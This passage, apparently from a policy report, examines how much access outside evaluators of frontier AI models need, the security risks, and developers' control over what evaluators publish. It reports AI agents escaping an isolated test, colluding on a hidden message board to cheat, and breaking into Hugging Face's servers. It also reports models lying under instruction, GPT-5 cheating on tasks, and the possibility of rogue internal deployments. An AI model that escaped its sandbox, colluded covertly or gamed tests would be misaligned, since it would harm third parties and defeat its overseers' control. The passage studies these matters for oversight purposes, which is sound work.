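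Goyal and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the case for black-box access, designed experiments that vary an auditor's resources separately. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor would see. The probe learns from labelled examples to answer the audit question. They varied the probe's access to the model's internal activity, the number of queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the output, then the last hidden layer (the internal layer nearest the output), then earlier layers back towards the input.

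One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. They scored the probes by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps, so lower is better.

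More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages.

Another task was to catch a developer falsifying evidence. The auditor sends a query, and the developer secretly runs the model on a different input and reports that response. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitute inputs that reversed the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same. Here they scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a falsified response a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

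With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probes scored about 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over all the amounts of data and computing power, access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the input the developer had actually used. Together these raised the average to only about 0.7, although probes did better with more queries, up to about 100 per model. The simulated developer passed on genuine internal activity from the wrong input. Forging the internal activity as well would take a developer more work, but the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe to detect it.

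The last task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model received hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

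Access to hidden layers mattered more here than the amount of data or the size of the probe. The last hidden layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each layer beyond it added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing access. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

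The scores behind these averages differ widely between models. Using only the reply text, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, a French company's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

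The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one unfamiliar setting, where a model changed its usual answer because the user had expressed a harmful intention, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored slightly below 0.50, no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies worse, and extra access did the same for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. An auditor looking for deception in GPT-5 would not know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would perform.

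The experiments have other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features, which are far from a frontier model. The lie-detection task used much larger models, but they were open-weight and the lies came from a benchmark. The main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results, though a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access. None of the tasks involved fine-tuning a model or reading its training data, so they don't show how much access evaluators need to measure a dangerous capability that safety training has suppressed.

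Even so, the results are useful when developers and evaluators negotiate access. A developer that refuses to reveal anything internal can reasonably offer more queries for a fairness audit, but this would be a poor offer if the auditor suspected the developer of falsifying replies. For detecting lies, a developer might provide most of the benefit by sharing the activity of a single layer, which is much less than full white-box access.

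### Three proposed levels for Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels (ALs) and matches them to three phrases in the code. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

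| Level and matching phrase | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Prompts and replies before release, with raw chains of thought, a helpful-only model, versions saved during training, and filters the evaluator can turn off | Sensitive topics in the training data and topics left out of it; the model's standing instructions; assurances about internal test results; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days |
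| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests; non-public settings for tools and data | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, "more innovative" | All internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses, and full access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access | More than 20 working days |

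The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a significant jump in capability. It reserves AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluator's results. In January 2026 it called AL2 "clearly within reach" and reported no public sign that outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

AL1 gives evaluators more access than the term "black-box" suggests. With a helpful-only model and the raw chain of thought, they can learn far more than a ChatGPT customer can. The weakest part of AL1 is the information about internal tests, which may be only a yes or no. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

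Developers have often given evaluators less time than even AL1 requires. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

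Access has improved in some respects since the paper came out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access that four companies gave METR for its risk report "unprecedented". But evaluators who want token probabilities, which AL2 includes, increasingly need a special arrangement with OpenAI.

The levels would make evaluations much easier to compare, but the paper bases "best practice" largely on what companies already do, so the minimum could fall if the leading developers all became less generous. The paper also lets a company choose different levels for the model, the information and the time, which is sensible but means that readers still need the details of each evaluation. It warns that these three are not substitutes for each other. Knowing everything about the training data, for example, may not help an evaluator find a backdoor by sending prompts.

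### What could leak

Besides stolen weights, developers worry about what evaluators learn. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and probes its filters learns which tricks defeat them, and that knowledge would be useful to a criminal. Someone who evaluates several companies might also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of such leaks, because developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors.

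*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access contributes to dangers such as model theft, sabotage, accidental exposure and stolen login details. The report comes from a task force at the think tank RUSI, which examined these risks with 39 experts and support from Google.

They found that no type of access is free of risk. Even someone who can only send prompts could use the replies to train another model, which is called distillation. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They rate the risk of theft and accidental exposure as high for permission to read the internals. Prompting and access to test results carry the lowest risk overall, though the risk of accidental exposure is still high for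 test results. Stolen login details, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends, make every other risk worse.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some are based on little evidence. Most of their real-world examples do not involve evaluators. The clearest one that involves outside researchers is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, and Meta had sent those researchers the model's weights. The leak is a good argument against handing over weights, but it is weak evidence about the risk from evaluators who use a model on the developer's machines. A developer could reduce the risk of sabotage by giving the evaluator a separate copy to alter, so that no change reaches the public version.

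### Ways to limit leaks

A developer can let evaluators work in a secure room at its own offices, where they can use almost any method on the model without the weights leaving the building. Other industries accept the expense of on-site access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. In AI, METR's *Updates* reported in October that METR had followed its three-week exercise at Anthropic with one of the same length on OpenAI's monitoring system. A colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, took part, and they again found new vulnerabilities.

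On-site work requires travel, background checks and staff to supervise visitors, and visitors can still remember what they saw. Non-disclosure agreements help, but Casper and colleagues doubt that, without legal support, a developer could enforce the rules on auditors as effectively as on its employees.

Evaluators can also work on locked-down computers that the developer supplies or approves. The developer can control which programs run, block copying and wipe the machine afterwards. But evaluators may struggle to use their own tools on such a machine, and a developer that monitors it can see the tests they design and prepare the model for them. A reasonable compromise would be to log what evaluators copy or export without recording everything they type.

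Remote access avoids the travel. With de facto white-box access, evaluators send their analysis to the developer's computers and get back only the results. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators write and debug their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real model. The developer has to build and maintain this system, and evaluators can do only what it supports. Researchers have not yet worked out how to make such a system flexible, comprehensive and secure at the same time.

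Giving access securely is difficult partly because results that look harmless can reveal a model's weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 1,000 numbers, an evaluator who sees both the lists and the results can solve for the whole table after 1,000 sufficiently different examples, just as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. Sharing a small part of the weights directly might be safer than sharing these results. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

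Some evaluations can work with less detail. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors using each layer's activity, averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers. They did this to keep the detectors small, but their method suggests that a developer could give evaluators a compressed summary and reveal less about the model's design.

Staged permissions limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen password. An evaluator starts with only the access that the first tests need and gets more when the work requires it. Accounts expire automatically, and logs record who opened which files. The main drawback is delay. An evaluator who notices something odd on the third day may have to wait for permission to pursue it, which is a serious handicap in an evaluation that lasts a week. The developer also needs people to handle these requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For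 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests appointing one person to coordinate with the evaluators, and using common standards so that the two sides do not have to negotiate every term from scratch.

Cryptography and special hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the weights. Such a proof would address falsified replies much more directly than a probe that looks for suspicious patterns. It would show that the evaluator and the developer's customers were given the same model only if the developer also supplied proofs for the public service.

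These methods are not ready for routine use on frontier models. They need to become more efficient at very large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For now, on-site work and controlled remote access are more practical. A developer can combine them by letting evaluators work mostly remotely and visit for the most sensitive parts.

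### Security at the evaluators

All these protections can fail if the evaluator is careless. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's replies. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something. METR also allows logins to most of its services only from approved devices, and tests its security at least once a year.

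Two incidents happened within the next three months despite these precautions, and METR (2026) disclosed them at the end of August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a control panel the researcher had written with AI. A bug in the panel silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the exposed page, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that software uses to reach a model) and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

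METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic and odd error messages seemed normal. It also had no bill to alert it and no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR's practice of separating sensitive work limited the harm, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

That separation was less successful in May. Attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database of test transcripts. A bug exposed unpublished data, and somebody had mistakenly put material from sensitive models into that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.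 The attackers had briefly probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken private data.

METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public websites onto separate systems and set up alerts for unusual use of API keys. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A university group or a small nonprofit probably could not do the same. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators pass a security assessment before they receive access. This is reasonable after incidents like these, but it would favour the few organisations with money. Their list of protections makes developers responsible for all the technical measures, such as hardware security keys and expiring passwords. But METR's incidents began on a researcher's own server and in METR's own database, where the evaluator has to take those measures itself.

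Neither incident involved a model's weights or internal activity. Both are reasons to keep sensitive material off evaluators' computers. Developers can do this and still give evaluators deeper access by having them work on the developer's machines. A thief could then steal less from evaluators, but evaluators would depend on the developer both for the evidence and for permission to take any of it away.

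## Who controls what an evaluator may publish

The developer that gives an evaluator access to a closed model usually also sets the terms for publication, so the evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it learned. In 2025, contracts required evaluators of GPT-5 to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let some evaluators publish their own conclusions, but kept the right to remove the evidence behind those conclusions.

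### Written approval for GPT-5

Several outside organisations tested GPT-5 before its release. METR estimated how long a task the model could complete on its own, SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology, and the security company Irregular published an assessment. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI summarised the outside work in its system card.

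METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on tests, based partly on another AI model's review of GPT-5's reasoning. The same review found GPT-5 cheating on many tasks. METR relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for what testing could not settle, such as how the company had trained the model, and these answers increased its confidence in the results.

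The published report left out some of the checklist's details and exact wording, as METR's Lucas Sato explained in an online comment. It also omitted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. But they made it harder for anyone else to judge OpenAI's assurances, where the exact wording matters. For example, a promise that OpenAI put no "direct" training pressure on the model's reasoning leaves open whether it applied indirect pressure.

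OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Testers could use their work for non-commercial research, but they needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The contracts made their own terms confidential, and they treated everything an unreleased model wrote, and any work a tester produced by using that model, as OpenAI's confidential information.

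Suppose a tester finds in July that an early version of a model lies about its mistakes. If OpenAI releases that version in August, another of the excerpts lets the tester publish results from the public model without OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI corrects the fault first, or never releases the model, the July results stay secret unless OpenAI agrees to publication. The public would then not learn of the problem, even if OpenAI had handled it very well. Most of the secrecy obligations in that excerpt expire after two years, which is a long time in AI, but those covering trade secrets last indefinitely.

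OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Both are reasonable aims, but the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to these grounds for refusing. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so OpenAI has not used its power to block all outside reports. But readers can't tell from these reports whether testers left out anything they expected OpenAI to object to.

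### A pilot without a veto

METR negotiated better terms for its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but had no right to approve it. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements.

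In the resulting report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make one very hard to shut down, but expected this to become more feasible within months. Under the contract terms OpenAI had published a few months earlier, a tester would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish a conclusion like this about an unreleased model.

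The pilot's terms still gave companies considerable protection. Any company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave without METR telling the public. A company could therefore read METR's private report on it and then withdraw. If a fifth company had joined, received an embarrassing report and left, the public report would have made the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

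METR also let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that it removed some interesting supporting details without noting the removals in the text.

METR was unusually frank about how its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the report. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A commenter on the summary concluded that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its findings, and leaving out weak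 claims is normally good practice. But readers would have found a comparison of the companies' safety useful, and METR had the information to attempt one.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that evaluators verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess companies' training processes as well as their finished models. Anthropic committed to providing this access whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

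"Employee-like" is vague, and the pledge did not settle what evaluators could publish. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave evaluators' findings little weight in decisions. Apollo proposed organising the work around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove and then report on publicly. A company that had made a claim in public would find it harder to keep the evaluators' findings about it private.

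Anthropic acted on its pledge on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

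A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table lists the main terms of the five agreements.

| Agreement | Team and duration | What evaluators can see | Staff interviews, payment and appeal | Limits on publication |
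|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records | Evaluators can talk to researchers, but cannot freely publish what they say | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
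| OpenAI with METR | Two planned assessments, the first of a single training run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing; appeals can go to executives and a board committee | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
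| OpenAI with Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | Goodfire publishes findings as the work progresses |

### What the new agreements allow

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how broad the access they give evaluators is. METR's staff at Anthropic have access like an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access at OpenAI is not comparable. Transluce can ask for more as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, although they may satisfy the looser White House accord. He also praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and points out that nobody had forced the company to admit them. Some former OpenAI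 safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI can fairly answer that these are pilots, and starting small lets both sides discover problems before evaluators get wider access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week exercise with a broader one in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details.

The restriction on internal-only models may matter more than the number of files an evaluator can open. Transluce will study at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. If that model deceived its users far more often than any released model, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but its public report would cover only the released models. This restriction resembles the 2025 contracts, which kept unreleased models' outputs confidential, and is stricter than METR's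 pilot in the spring, which led to public conclusions about the companies' internal agents.

Apollo negotiated a different compromise over interviews. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo might check whether the test records lack an entry for it. If there are no such records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

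The rule has some merit because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it helps least when written records are incomplete, which is when evaluators most need to ask people what happened. Employees may also be less willing to talk if they expect the evaluator to check their statements with management.

Apollo and Transluce can at least describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI approved or refused and how this affected its findings. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators used the same standard, readers could compare assessments without piecing together the terms of each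 one from announcements and blog posts.

An evaluator who disagrees with OpenAI over a redaction has limited options. Transluce would start with its contact at the company, then go to senior executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also take concerns directly to the committee. The committee is part of the foundation's board, so it is more independent than the staff responsible for the model, but it is still within OpenAI's organisation. Transluce's best protection may be that it has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

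### The redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows what such terms can mean in practice. METR investigated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the acceleration comes from using AI to do the research. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, people outside the company may have less time to notice a problem and respond.

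The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing levels and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

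METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR team was not unanimous and said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

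Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing any of these headline conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR included a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could learn that METR had seen important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but not what these contained.

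The public evidence is much less conclusive than the missing material seems to have been. It consists mainly of an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed other assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

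Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. METR had further evidence that pointed towards a figure of about two, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

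Readers have to trust an evaluator more when the hidden evidence is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read it differently, which is a strong reason to want them to see it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had made a general version of this argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too new for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model improves on an alignment benchmark, they often can't tell whether it has become safer or has learned to game the test.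 Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check. In Cotra's view, the field can't develop proper standards while the evidence stays hidden.

This is a serious objection to confidential audits in their present form, because an evaluator who publishes only a verdict gives other researchers very little to learn from or correct. The objection is weaker for narrow questions of fact, such as whether a company's monitors were running on a certain day.

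Anthropic also limited the investigation itself. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is in some ways worse than a redaction, because Anthropic has no finding to release later. METR did disclose the change. In the spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without readers knowing.

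The assessment shows what can happen when an evaluator controls its conclusions but not the evidence, which stays in the company's hands. It is an imperfect test of the agreement Anthropic announced in October, because the work began two months earlier.

### Why companies redact

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly defended the redactions in remarks that Brinsa relays from the Associated Press. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. Anthropic also mentioned information that could help malicious actors in its October announcement.

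The argument about other developers combines a commercial reason with a safety one, as does other secrecy about how developers build their models. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more for a particular redaction, since either would lead the company to hide the same material.

The argument is probably stronger for some of the hidden evidence than for the rest. A rival might use a detailed account of research bottlenecks to decide where to put its engineers, and it would learn something about Anthropic's future models from a forecast. It would learn much less about how to improve its own algorithms from an overall estimate of progress in algorithms. But METR warned that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information, so some of the evidence may be sensitive in ways outsiders cannot see.

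On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's redacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted version or the missing information. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off.

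Byrne replied the same day, narrowing his request to a confidential copy by 11 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

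Byrne has the stronger argument. Members of Parliament do not build rival models, so the risk to Anthropic is a leak, which is a reason to arrange secure access. The committee could, for example, read the report in a supervised room with help from a technical adviser. Anthropic might still worry that many other legislatures would ask for the same treatment, and each additional reader would add to the risk. But the company is asking a parliament to accept the judgement of an evaluator that the company invited.

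Anthropic could also make METR's work easier to check without releasing everything now. It could promise to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, when rivals would gain less from it. Or it could let a second group of evaluators see the same material and say publicly whether they agreed with METR. If their estimate was very different, readers would know not to rely too heavily on METR's figure of two.

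### Money, friendships and future access

Control over publication matters less if evaluators are willing to press a company for more disclosure. Critics doubt that evaluators can do this while they depend on the company for access and sometimes for money.

Payment is the easiest problem to address. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to compensate all its outside assessors, directly or by covering their use of its models, and that compensation never depended on the results. Some assessors declined. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. Transluce and its staff are not taking payment from OpenAI for their pilot.

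METR says it is funded by donations and cannot accept them from employees of frontier AI companies or anyone acting at their direction. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but companies still give METR model access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, which would be expensive to replace. Losing that support in a dispute could therefore hurt METR, even though the company had never paid it a fee.

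Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the idea. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but it is less useful as an outside check because most of the findings go to the people whose work Goodfire is examining.

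Personal ties are harder to avoid in a small field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. One member of the November team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

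When such ties are disclosed, readers can take them into account, but they still can't tell how much the ties affected a report. A waiting period before an evaluator could join a company would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, and OpenAI's protocols for its November agreements include cooling-off periods. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. This screening protects the assessment but also gives OpenAI some influence over who carries it out.

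Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The last point is correct, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Still, METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly judged the company's evidence inadequate to support one of its safety conclusions, although it agreed with the conclusion. By August Anthropic had given METR far more internal data. The November report also criticised the redactions, and its central finding was uncomfortable for a company that says AI progress should slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply confirmed what they already believed.

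METR is also one of the best-known evaluators, so Anthropic would attract a lot of criticism if it cut METR off after an unfavourable report. A smaller evaluator would have less protection. If a company chose someone else for its next assessment because of a disagreement over publication, outsiders might never learn the reason.

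## What outside investigators could examine after the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but many of them began exchanging messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they copied private data and source code. An unreleased research model did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, played a smaller part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 20 July the company linked the attack to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

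Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept quiet, because it had already detected the break-in and found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. An article in Fortune (2026) was therefore a little too strong in arguing that, if OpenAI had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incident or required its disclosure. But the argument holds for what happened before the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had used a hidden message board throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating, which outsiders know only because OpenAI told them.

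### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which the two sides agreed on 29 July. The team, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, had seven questions to answer: which models took part and whether OpenAI had meant to release them, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed to their behaviour.

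The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full board, but the board arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August, and they used the visit to estimate how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of the 15 among their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in,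 so the investigators warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events.

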